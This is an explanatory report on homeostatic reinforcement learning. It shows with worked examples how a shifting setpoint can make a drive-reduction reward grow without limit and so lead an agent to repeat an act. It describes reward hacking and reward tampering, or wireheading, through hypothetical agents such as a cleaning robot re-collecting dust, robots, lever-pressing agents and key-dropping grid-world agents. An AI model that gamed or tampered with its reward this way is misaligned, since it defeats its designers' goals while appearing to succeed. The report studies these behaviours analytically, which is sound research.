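# Reward hacking through shifting setpoints: how drive-reduction reward can make an agent seek repeated reinforcement

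## Needs, setpoints and rewards

A thermostat switches the heater on when a room is colder than a target temperature. Noba's *Drive States*, a psychology textbook module, uses the thermostat to introduce homeostasis, the process by which bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Both a thermostat and a body need one part that measures the current level and compares it with an ideal level, the setpoint, and another that moves the current level back when the two differ.

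Suppose a heater is miswired so that each time it fires, it also turns up its own thermostat. The room starts at 18 degrees and the dial at 20, and each firing raises both by one degree. After ten firings the room has reached 28 degrees, but the dial is at 30, so the gap is still two degrees and will never close. If each firing moved the dial by only half a degree, the room and dial would meet at 22 after four firings. If it moved the dial by two degrees, the gap would widen every time the heater fired.

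The heater follows a fixed rule and learns nothing. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the score rises when some internal quantity moves closer to its setpoint, much as eating relieves hunger. If the act that closes the gap also moves the setpoint, the program may learn to repeat the act for as long as it runs, without ever closing the gap for good. Whether this repetition increases the program's total score depends on exactly how the score is defined.

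### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a program that plays a game, a robot's controller, or an animal in a model of behaviour. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings (which may include its own battery or stomach), takes an action, and receives a reward, a single number that can be positive, zero or negative. It chooses actions using its policy, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Many policies give each action a probability instead of naming one. Learning here means changing the policy to get more reward.

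The agent adds up reward over the future, and this sum is the return. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the two extremes: at γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and at γ = 1 it weighs all future rewards equally.

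Discounting matters most for acts that bring relief at once and a loss later. If an act gives a reward of 1 now and −1 on the next step, its return is 1 − γ. That return is 0 for an agent with γ = 1, 0.1 for an agent with γ = 0.9, and 1 for an agent with γ = 0, which ignores the later loss.

This leaves open where the rewards come from. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that in standard reinforcement learning, the system's designer sets them in advance. A game has a score, and a warehouse robot can earn a point per parcel, but nobody assigns points to a rat.

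### Internal state, setpoint and drive

In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's rewards come from its own physiology. They described the body by a list of regulated quantities, such as glucose level and temperature. The current value of such a quantity is the internal state, h, and its ideal value is the setpoint, h*. The drive, D, is a number that measures how far the internal state is from the setpoint. For a single quantity the simplest choice is the plain distance:

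D = |h* − h|

Other formulas also work, since Yoshida and colleagues require only that a drive function have its minimum at the setpoint and rise steadily as the internal state moves away. When there are several needs, one formula combines all the distances from their setpoints into a single number.

If a robot's battery holds 50 watt-hours and its setpoint is 80, the drive is 30. Charging at the dock adds 10 watt-hours and reduces the drive to 20. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward for charging is that reduction of 10. The reward is negative when an action moves the internal state away from the setpoint, so a meal that gives a hungry animal a positive reward can give a full one a negative reward by taking it further above its setpoint.

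The drive falls when the internal state, h, moves toward the setpoint, h*, and it falls just as much when h* moves toward h. A setpoint shift is a change in h*. Keramati and Gutkin held the setpoint fixed, but they listed this among the assumptions that later work might relax. They suggested that a setpoint that adapts to experience could explain tolerance, and through it drug addiction and obesity. This idea has since been developed in detail in a computational model of cocaine use.

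A setpoint can shift without anything being wrong. In allostasis, the setpoint changes with experience or expected demand. For example, a body that anticipates a strain adjusts its setpoint beforehand to prepare. (Some writers use the term more loosely, for any way of staying stable by changing physiology or behaviour.) The badly wired heater is different because its dial moves in response to the heater firing, regardless of the coming weather.

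### Hull's theory of drive reduction

The idea that animals learn through relief is much older than reinforcement learning. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, built a general theory of behaviour on it in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). For Hull, a need was an unmet biological requirement, and drive was the arousal it produced. In Dewey's (2007) textbook account, drive was uncomfortable and the animal tried to get rid of it.

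In Hull's theory, if an animal responds to a stimulus and its need lessens soon afterwards, it learns to respond to that stimulus in the same way. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food will press more readily when it is next hungry and near the lever. Hull called this primary reinforcement. Ivan Pavlov and the American psychologist Edwin Guthrie had emphasized contiguity, the occurrence of two events close together in time. Hull also required contiguity, but he thought the lessening of a need was what strengthened the response.

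Hull never quite settled whether reinforcement depends on reducing a need or reducing the bodily signal that accompanies it, such as hunger pangs. According to Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, Hull's 1943 book first referred to the need, then a few pages later preferred the signal, and returned to the need in the formal postulate. Part of the difficulty was that food takes time to repair a deficit, while reinforcement has to follow the act closely. Six years later, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, Hull chose the signal, tying reinforcement to a drop in "the receptor discharge characteristic of a need". The distinction matters when an agent can silence the signal without reducing the need.

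The word "drive" has changed meaning since Hull. His drive was a force that energised behaviour, and in the 1949 equations it multiplies the strength of a habit. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, drive is only a measure of how far the agent's internal state is from its setpoint.

Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s and then lost ground. Keramati and Gutkin list three faults. The theory has trouble explaining why animals act before they are in need. It also fails to explain how money, or a light that predicts food, becomes motivating, since neither reduces a drive. Finally, food injected into a vein meets a need without rewarding the animal, contrary to the theory. The second criticism is a little unfair to Hull, because his 1949 list includes a corollary that a neutral stimulus becomes reinforcing itself if it regularly accompanies reinforcement.

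The more serious objection is that Hull's law cannot explain why animals act before a need arises. Maximising the return can explain this. Keramati and Gutkin use an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. When the experimenters gave the cue but withheld the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. An agent that considered only its present drive would have no reason to do this, since its temperature is still normal when the cue appears. An agent that maximises its return will accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

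### Three reasons for repeating a rewarded act

Hull's theory suggests that when a need returns, an animal will repeat the act that relieved it before. But needs return in different ways, and an agent may also keep repeating an act when a better option is available.

**The internal state decays.** In ordinary hunger, the body uses up what it has eaten, and its internal state drifts away from a fixed setpoint. Early homeostatic reinforcement learning left out this drift. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) observed that its agents could reach the setpoint once and then do nothing forever, whereas a real animal has to eat again a few hours later, and they added the drift. If the robot's battery loses 10 watt-hours an hour and a visit to the dock restores 10, the robot will go to the dock every hour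 for as long as it runs. The repeated visits are correct behaviour because they keep the battery close to 80, as its owner wanted.

**The act moves the setpoint.** In this case the battery doesn't drain, and each visit to the dock adds 10 watt-hours to both the charge and the setpoint. (The battery is large enough that its capacity doesn't matter.) The charge starts at 50 and the setpoint at 80. After three visits, the charge is 80 and the setpoint is 110, so the drive is still 30. With a fixed setpoint, the same visits would have reduced the drive to zero. Only this case is the subject of this report, and the other two matter mainly because an observer can mistake them for it.

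A rise in the setpoint is easily mistaken for decay, because a loss of 10 from the battery and a rise of 10 in the setpoint have the same effect on the drive. Someone who records only the drive, or only how often the robot visits the dock, cannot tell which has happened. Telling them apart requires recording the battery level h and the setpoint h* separately, or keeping the setpoint fixed and seeing whether the visits stop.

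**The agent has failed to find a better strategy.** Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for finishing the task and for relieving three simulated needs, one of which fell whenever the agent picked something up. Some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. The needs grew back on their own, so picking up the key could always provide a little more relief, but the other two needs kept rising and the average return was about −0.94. Metoyer then worked out routes to the goal on 200 layouts of the grid, and on every layout the best of these routes earned more than the key-dropping did.

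At this rate of need growth, nearly all of the best routes included one extra drop and pick-up on the way to the goal, but the agents kept repeating these steps and never finished. No setpoint moved, and the agents were doing badly by their own reward, so better training might fix the problem. Better training would not help if the reward counted the relief but left out the movement of the setpoint. An agent that kept going back to the dock would then be doing well by its reward, and a more capable learner would find the dock sooner.

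### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects a reward while defeating the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and traces it to two overlapping causes: a reward that fails to express what the designer wanted, and an environment with bugs or gaps that let the agent bypass the challenge. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up could earn more points by emptying its bag on the carpet and picking up the same dust again.

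Reward tampering, also known as wireheading, is reward hacking by changing the reward process itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that the function receives. The cleaning robot would tamper with the function by rewriting the program that awards its points, and with the information by holding a picture of dust in front of its sensor. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from gaming a reward function, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. The second usage is more convenient when the same agent might either game the reward function or tamper with it.

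A moving setpoint can occur with or without reward tampering. The setpoint is part of the formula for drive, so an agent that shifts it to gain reward has tampered with its reward process. The robot with the altered software need not do this. If going to the dock yields reward, the robot goes there for that reward, and the setpoint rises as a side effect, without the robot aiming to raise it. This is still reward hacking, because the owner wanted the battery at 80 watt-hours and its charge instead climbs past 110.

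## How drive-reduction reward works when the setpoint is fixed

If the robot's setpoint stays at 80 watt-hours, the robot cannot accumulate unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery, because losing charge reduces its total reward by as much as regaining that charge increases it. This holds for any drive function, but the choice of function still affects how much reward the agent gets from a given meal or drink.

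### A drive function for several needs

For several needs, Keramati and Gutkin take the distance of each internal state from its setpoint, raise it to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root:

D(h) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h stands for the whole list of internal states. If an action moves that list from hₜ to hₜ₊₁, the reward is

r = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

In the 2014 paper, the exponents must satisfy n > m > 1. For a single need, the formula reduces to the distance from the setpoint raised to the power n/m. Since n is larger than m, the drive climbs more steeply the further the internal state is from its setpoint. Needs also compete with one another because m is larger than 1.

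Published versions of this condition differ. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) gives the same formula with the condition m > n > 2. Yoshida and colleagues give m > n > 1 but swap the two letters in the formula, so their condition matches the 2014 one. The 2011 condition looks like a mistake. With n smaller than m, the drive grows more slowly farther from the setpoint, so a meal would be worth less to a hungrier animal, the opposite of what Keramati and Gutkin conclude.

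With n = 4, m = 2, and water as the only need, the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. An animal that is 6 units short of water has a drive of 36. If it drinks 2 units, it is 4 short and its drive is 16, so its reward is 36 − 16 = 20. The table gives the reward for other cases.

| Shortfall before drinking | Drinks 1 unit | Drinks 2 units | Drinks 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 11 | 20 | 32 |
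| 3 units | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 unit | 1 | 0 | −8 |

For the thirstiest animal, a larger drink always brings more reward, and any given drink brings more reward to a thirstier animal. The reward falls below zero only when the overshoot is larger than the original shortfall. The reward of −8 is for an animal that needed 1 unit but drank 4, overshooting by 3. An animal that is 3 units short and drinks 4 overshoots by only 1, so its reward is still positive, at 8.

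Rats behave roughly as the first two patterns predict. When each extra portion of food takes more lever presses than the last, they press for longer if the portions are bigger or the rats are hungrier. Many theories would predict this, so the overshoot is a better test, because earlier models that multiplied the size of a reward by the level of deprivation predict that reward keeps rising with dose.

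The steepening curve also makes the agent risk-averse. In the top row, a guaranteed drink of 2 units gives a reward of 20, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing gives 16 on average. Hunger reduces the reward for drinking because the two needs compete. If the agent is also 6 units short of food, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or 50.9. Drinking 2 units lowers the drive to 39.4, so the reward is 11.5 instead of 20.

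None of this follows from drive reduction alone. If drive is the plain distance |h* − h|, a drink of 2 units gives a reward of exactly 2 to any animal at least 2 units below its setpoint. In the referees' reports that eLife published on the 2014 paper, one referee suspected that the results came from tuning free parameters. Keramati and Gutkin replied that for each experiment they had fitted the parameters to the first part of the data and used the same values to predict the rest. The values differed between experiments, which they attributed to the animals being different species.

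### Why a cycle earns nothing

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. Without discounting, the total reward over three steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

D₁ and D₂ each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. This cancelling is called telescoping, and it works for any number of steps. After T steps,

total reward = D₀ − D_T

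Total reward depends only on the starting drive and the final drive, so an agent that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall, however much relief it had on the way. For example, the thirsty animal earns 20 by drinking 2 units and loses 20 when its body uses them up.

Drive is never negative, so the total reward can never exceed D₀. An animal that starts 6 units short can accumulate at most 36 over its life, however often it drinks. It still has a reason to keep drinking, because each drink offsets the negative reward it received as it became thirstier. The limit can also be used to check an artificial agent, because an undiscounted total above the agent's starting drive means that something other than a net fall in drive is producing reward.

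The cancellation requires the drive at the end of each step to equal the drive at the start of the next. A fixed setpoint guarantees this if the agent measures its internal state correctly. If the setpoint moves between the two measurements, the two drives can differ.

### Adding the discount factor

With discounting, the intermediate drives no longer cancel completely. D₁ enters the first reward as −D₁, at full weight, and the second reward as +γD₁. What remains is −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. If the agent runs forever and its drive stays within some bound, the whole sum is

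return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

If the run stops after T steps, the sum in brackets ends at D_{T−1} and the return loses a further γ^(T−1)D_T.

The total reward still cannot exceed D₀, because every term in the brackets is zero or more. It equals D₀ only if the agent reaches the setpoint in a single step and stays there. Each later step away from the setpoint reduces the total.

Suppose the animal starts 6 units short, γ is 0.9, and each drink supplies 2 units. If it drinks three times in a row, its drive goes 36, 16, 4, 0 and its rewards are 20, 12 and 4. The return is 20 + 10.8 + 3.24, or 34.04. If it first becomes 2 units thirstier and then drinks four times, its drive goes 36, 64, 36, 16, 4, 0 and its return is 24.77. Without discounting, both returns would be 36.

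Discounting gives a cycle a small positive return, because the reward for relief comes before the penalty for getting thirsty again. An animal that alternates forever between 6 and 4 units short of the setpoint has a return of about 10.5, compared with 0 for one that stays at 6. The higher return reflects a real benefit, since the alternating animal spends half its time less thirsty. It is still far less than the 34.04 the animal would get by drinking until it reached the setpoint.

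### Maximising reward and minimising deviation

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive, so it can raise its return only by lowering the sum in the brackets, which is its total future drive with later steps counting for less. The policy that earns the most discounted drive-reduction reward therefore also keeps discounted deviation from the setpoint lowest, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem.

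The theorem requires γ to be less than 1. At γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero, and the deviations drop out of the return. All routes to the setpoint then earn the same return, including one that nearly kills the animal. The theorem also requires a fixed setpoint, because the derivation relies on the cancellation between steps.

Keramati and Gutkin proved this result for paths that end at the setpoint. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, extend it to an agent that regulates itself indefinitely. In continuous time, the return is D₀ plus ln γ times the integral of discounted future drive. The factor ln γ is negative, and at γ = 0.9 it is −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the discrete-time version. Laurencon and colleagues proved the continuous-time form in 2021 using integration by parts, where the discrete-time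 proof uses a telescoping sum.

Discounting favours the shortest path to the setpoint because every extra step away from it is penalised, and early steps are penalised most. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to someone who has an hour to walk from a drop-off point to a pick-up point on a hill and wants to spend as little time as possible high up. The best plan is to go straight down, stay at the bottom, and climb again only at the end. They predict that an animal offered two outcomes, one that moves it toward the setpoint and one that moves it away by the same amount, will take the helpful one first.

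But a direct route may not be available. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of infection, where a fever moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps the immune system recover. The best policy is the one with the lowest total discounted drive, even if it raises drive at first.

The same formula shows how far an agent should prepare for trouble. In the 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin consider an animal at its normal temperature that learns from a cue that cold is coming. It can shiver in advance. Since its starting drive is zero, its return is

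−(1 − γ) × (drive after shivering + γ × drive after the cold)

When γ is close to 1, the best choice is to warm up by half the expected drop. An animal expecting to lose 2 degrees should warm up by about 1, so that it spends one step 1 degree too warm and one step 1 degree too cold. If drive steepens with distance from the setpoint, these two small deviations produce less total drive than a single large one. If drive flattens with distance, it is best not to warm up at all, so the 2011 condition on the exponents also contradicts this result.

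Keramati and Gutkin also suggested that the theorem explains why animals discount the future. A referee called this argument "bizarre", because an animal dies once its body temperature reaches 45°C and so does not need discounting to deter it from going there and back. The referee thought uncertainty about the future was a more plausible reason to discount. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation, and added simulations in which agents learned to avoid extreme states without visiting them.

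The simulations only partly address the referee's worry about states from which there is no return. The agents started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit at a time, and none of the 100,000 went further than 61 units from it in 1,500 trials. But that is about twice their starting distance, and they could always turn back. The explanation of discounting is also limited, because the theorem shows only that an animal rewarded by *changes* in drive ought to discount. An agent that lost reward at every step in proportion to its drive would take the short path even without discounting.

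### The link to reward shaping

Designers of artificial agents ran into the problem of cycles independently. An agent can find it hard to learn from a reward that arrives only at the end of a task, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards can backfire, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

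Klassen (2016) works through a similar case with a bicycle in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point each time. With no discounting, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who ran into this problem in 1998. They had rewarded their agent for driving toward the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

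The solution is to charge for retreat as much as the agent earns for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this addition never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that other kinds of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each place closer to the goal, a move back loses the 3 points that the move forward gained. The round trip then loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added anything.

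Drive-reduction reward is almost of this form. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping term is D(hₜ) − γD(hₜ₊₁). Drive-reduction reward has no γ, so it equals the shaping term with a small charge taken off:

D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁) = [D(hₜ) − γD(hₜ₊₁)] − (1 − γ)D(hₜ₊₁)

The shaping term, in square brackets, does not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a penalty at every step, proportional to the drive at the end of that step. An agent rewarded for drive reduction should therefore behave exactly like one penalized at each step for its deviation from the setpoint. This is Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, derived in a different way. When γ = 1, the penalty disappears and only the shaping term is left, so an undiscounted agent has no reason to choose one path to the setpoint over another.

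Even if penalizing deviation from the setpoint leads to the same best policy, drive reduction has the advantage of giving the agent a positive signal as soon as it does something helpful. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several reward definitions and found that the one based on differences in drive worked best.

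### Saccharin and mistaken relief

Animals will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. This is a classic objection to drive-reduction theories, because saccharin does not change the internal state and so should not be rewarding under those theories.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain does not wait to measure the relief. It estimates from taste and smell how much good the food will do. If k̂ is the estimated effect of a mouthful on the internal state, the reward is

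r = D(h) − D(h + k̂)

The internal state changes by the true effect, k. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes k̂ positive even though k is zero. The same assumption explains why food can be rewarding hours before the body has digested it, and why food injected into a vein, which the animal never tastes, is not rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin's best evidence is a 1969 experiment by McFarland on thirsty pigeons. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working and a new yellow key supplied water instead, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst eased. The second group never learned to use it. When birds received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped pecking. The birds therefore learned from the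 water they tasted, but all the water they received reduced their thirst, as the model requires. The model reproduces these results, but Keramati and Gutkin set the estimate for the tube to zero themselves, so the simulation does not show how a bird would arrive at that estimate.

The reply explains ordinary eating and drinking convincingly, but it works less well for saccharin. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theorem holds only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and Yoshida and colleagues assume in 2025 that taste is an unbiased predictor of a food's effect. The theorem does not apply to saccharin because the estimate based on its taste is plainly biased.

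Suppose an animal is 6 units short of energy, with the squared drive used earlier, and each sip of saccharin tastes as if it supplied 2 units. The first sip earns 36 − 16 = 20. The animal is still 6 units short, so the second sip also earns 20. After two sips the total is 40, which is above the ceiling of 36, and it can grow without limit even though the setpoint has not moved. The cancellation fails because the animal expects its drive to fall to 16 after each sip, but its drive is still 36 before the next.

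An animal might learn from experience that saccharin does not feed it. One referee pointed Keramati and Gutkin to a 2012 paper by Beeler and colleagues, whose title states that taste without nutrition "fails to sustain" the reinforcing properties of food. Keramati and Gutkin then added that learned estimates can adjust to a food's true value, though they also allow for estimates fixed by evolution. Without an independent way to tell which kind of estimate an animal has, the theory can accommodate either result, because it can attribute a loss of saccharin's appeal to a learned estimate and lasting appeal to an innate one.

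Mistaken estimates cannot explain why animals go on eating when they are full. An animal at its setpoint should find sweet food unrewarding, because the taste predicts an overshoot. To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, T, for very tasty food:

r = D(h) − D(h + k) + T

In the simulation, agents that started 50 units below the setpoint ate ordinary food until they reached it. With tastier food of the same nutritional value, they settled above it. For a squared drive, a taste bonus of T per mouthful has the same effect as a fixed setpoint that is T/(2k) higher, where k is the number of units a mouthful supplies. If T is 8 and k is 2, the agent behaves as if its setpoint were 2 units higher. The equivalent setpoint rises as the food becomes less nutritious. For a food with no calories there is no equivalent setpoint, because k is zero and every mouthful earns the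 full bonus. Adding the bonus means accepting much of the original objection, since it rewards something other than reducing the drive.

Other rewards, such as company and novelty, meet no obvious bodily need, and Keramati and Gutkin left these two out of their theory. Yoshida and colleagues go further, citing proposals that people's financial goals act as setpoints for money and that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates hunger. Testing these proposals requires a way to measure the setpoint separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, any repeated activity could count as evidence of a need.

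When eLife's editors first rejected the paper, they asked how the theory could account for obesity and drug-taking, which do not keep the body stable. Keramati and Gutkin appealed, and the revised paper included the overeating simulation. They told the editors that they were preparing a separate model for drug addiction.

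## What happens to the reward when the setpoint moves

Keramati and Gutkin write the reward for an action in two ways, both starting from the drive before the step. The first subtracts the drive after the step. The second adds the action's effect, such as the sugar in a meal, to the present internal state and subtracts the drive of the resulting state. The two rewards are equal if the setpoint is fixed. They can differ if the setpoint moves during the step, because the first depends on both the meal and the new setpoint, while the second reflects only the meal.

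### Charged and uncharged shifts

To keep track of which setpoint a drive refers to, write it as D(h; h*), the drive of an internal state h measured against a setpoint h*. During step t the internal state moves from hₜ to hₜ₊₁ and the setpoint moves from hₜ* to hₜ₊₁*. If the reward charges the agent for the shift, it is

r = D(hₜ; hₜ*) − D(hₜ₊₁; hₜ₊₁*)

If the shift is uncharged, the reward uses the old setpoint at both ends of the step:

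r = D(hₜ; hₜ*) − D(hₜ₊₁; hₜ*)

A robot's battery holds 50 watt-hours, its setpoint is 80, and each visit to the dock raises both by 10. Its drive, the gap between the two, is 30 both before and after a visit, so the charged reward, which uses the new setpoint after the visit, is 0. The uncharged reward uses the old setpoint of 80 throughout, so the drive falls from 30 to 20 and the reward is 10.

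A designer can end up with the uncharged rule just by computing the reward at the moment of relief, before the setpoint has had time to respond. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017), the reward for an infusion is the fall in distance to the setpoint that the animal anticipates, while each infusion separately and slowly raises the setpoint. The shift is uncharged as long as the animal's forecast leaves out the later rise. Yoshida and colleagues note that homeostatic reinforcement learning could be extended to a setpoint under dynamic control, and anyone who builds such an extension has to choose between the two rules.

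The comparison of the two rules, the formulas for the uncharged rule and the numerical examples below are derived here from little more than the definition of drive. The ceiling on total reward under a fixed setpoint and the theorem on changing potentials discussed at the end of the section are published results.

### The extra term

Under the charged rule, the drive at the end of each step equals the drive at the start of the next, even if the setpoint moves. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, as they did with a fixed setpoint, and the undiscounted total reward is again D₀ − D_T.

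Under the uncharged rule, a step ends with the drive measured against the old setpoint and the next step starts with the drive measured against the new one. The gap between those two numbers is

Sₜ₊₁ = D(hₜ₊₁; hₜ₊₁*) − D(hₜ₊₁; hₜ*)

This is the amount of drive that the shift creates. It is positive when the setpoint moves away from the internal state and negative when it moves closer. The uncharged reward for a step equals the charged reward plus this amount, so over T steps

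uncharged total = D₀ − D_T + (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T)

The first part can never exceed D₀, but the sum in brackets has no such limit because each shift that recreates drive adds to it. The agent collects the added amount as reward when it relieves the drive again.

In the simplest case, the drive is just the distance between the internal state, which starts at 0, and the setpoint, which starts at 1. Each lever press raises the internal state by 1 and then raises the setpoint by 1.

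| Press | Drive before | Drive once h has risen | Drive once h* has risen | Uncharged reward | Charged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10th | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All ten | | | | 10 | 0 |

The gap before every press is 1, so the tenth press earns as much reward as the first. After ten presses, the agent is as far from its setpoint as when it began. The uncharged rule has given it 10 units of reward, ten times the most it could have earned with a fixed setpoint, and the charged rule has given it none.

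Discounting limits the return from repeated pressing but does not remove the incentive. Under the uncharged rule, an agent that presses forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that discounts less gains more from the loop. With a fixed setpoint, the return could not exceed 1 in either case.

How much extra reward the agent can earn depends on how far the setpoint moves compared with the internal state. In the miswired heater, a setpoint that moved half a degree per firing met the room temperature after four firings. Starting from a gap of 2 degrees, the first three firings earn 1 each under the uncharged rule. The fourth earns 0, because it takes the room from half a degree below the setpoint to half a degree above it. The total is 3, against a ceiling of 2. A fifth firing would lose 1, so a well-trained agent stops before it. With very small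 presses, the total approaches D₀/(1 − k), where D₀ is the starting drive and k is the setpoint's movement as a fraction of the internal state's. The agent can earn twice its starting drive at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. It can keep earning reward indefinitely only when k reaches 1.

If the setpoint moves further than the internal state and the drive steepens with distance, the agent receives more reward as its condition gets worse. Suppose the drive is the squared distance, and each press raises the internal state by 1 and the setpoint by 2. If the gap is 1 before the first press, it is 2 before the second, 3 before the third and so on. The uncharged rewards are 1, 3, 5 and so on, which would look like steady improvement to an owner who watched only those rewards. Over ten presses they total 100, while the gap grows from 1 to 11. Under the charged rule, the same ten presses total 1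 − 121, or −120.

### Shifts the agent does not cause

The uncharged rule also goes wrong when the setpoint moves on its own, as it does in allostasis. Suppose an agent is at its setpoint of 0 and learns from a cue that the setpoint will soon rise to 2. It can raise its internal state by 2 either before or after the shift.

Under the charged rule, preparing early gives the agent a reward of −2, then +2 when the setpoint arrives. Waiting gives −2 when the setpoint moves, then +2 when the agent catches up. Without discounting, both plans total 0. Under the uncharged rule, the setpoint's move gives no reward, so preparing early totals −2 and waiting totals +2. The agent gets 4 more by letting the need arise.

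An agent built to handle a moving setpoint, but rewarded by the uncharged rule, would lose the ability to prepare for the setpoint's changes. That ability to anticipate was the main advantage of homeostatic reinforcement learning over Hull's theory. The ethanol experiment and the shivering example are not affected, because in both the disturbance changes body temperature, not the setpoint.

### Charging and heavy discounting

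If the reward includes the change in drive caused by a setpoint shift, the return still cannot exceed D₀ at any discount factor. The return is still D₀ minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of later drives, and no drive is negative. The only difference is that each drive now uses the setpoint in force at that moment. Metoyer proves this bound for a reward with a fixed target and lets the agent reset its own needs to zero. The proof allows this reset because zero is a value that the drive can take. The same reasoning covers a setpoint shift whose effect is included in the reward, since the shift changes the drive from one permissible value to another.

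What charging cannot do is make the agent care about costs that arrive late. Suppose one press relieves 1 unit of drive now and raises the setpoint by 2 units ten steps later. The agent is well below its setpoint and the drive is the plain distance, so the value of the press is

1 − 2γ¹⁰

The press is worth −0.81 at γ = 0.99, so the agent does not press the lever. At γ = 0.9 it is worth +0.30, so the agent presses, even though doing so leaves it permanently 1 unit worse off. The break-even point is near γ = 0.933, where γ¹⁰ is one half. Under the uncharged rule, the press would be worth 1 at any discount factor.

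An impatient agent will also repeat the act. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 starts 10 units below its setpoint and presses at every step. Its gap shrinks by 1 per step and reaches 0 after ten steps. Then the delayed shifts begin to arrive. Each shift adds 2 to the gap while the current press removes 1, so the gap widens by 1 per step for as long as the agent runs. This policy has a return of 3.03, compared with 0 for never pressing. At γ = 0.99, the same policy has a return of −80.9.

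A moving setpoint can therefore produce endless, worsening repetition even when the reward counts every shift in full, but for a different reason. One agent keeps pressing because its reward omits the deviation that the shifts cause. The impatient agent's reward includes this deviation, but the agent gives it little weight, so it is behaving correctly by its own standard of discounted deviation. A longer horizon would change the impatient agent's behaviour, while the other agent would behave the same and get a higher return.

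The longer the delay before the setpoint shifts, the longer the agent's horizon must be for it to refuse the press. For a press that relieves 1 and later adds 2, the break-even discount factor (γ) is 0.5 if the shift comes one step later, 0.933 for ten steps, 0.993 for a hundred and 0.9993 for a thousand. Metoyer trained agents with γ = 0.99, a common choice. Such an agent would refuse the press with a ten-step delay but accept it with a hundred-step delay, where it is worth +0.27. The slow setpoint in the model of Keramati and colleagues is therefore worrying, because relief is rapid and the shift builds up over days.

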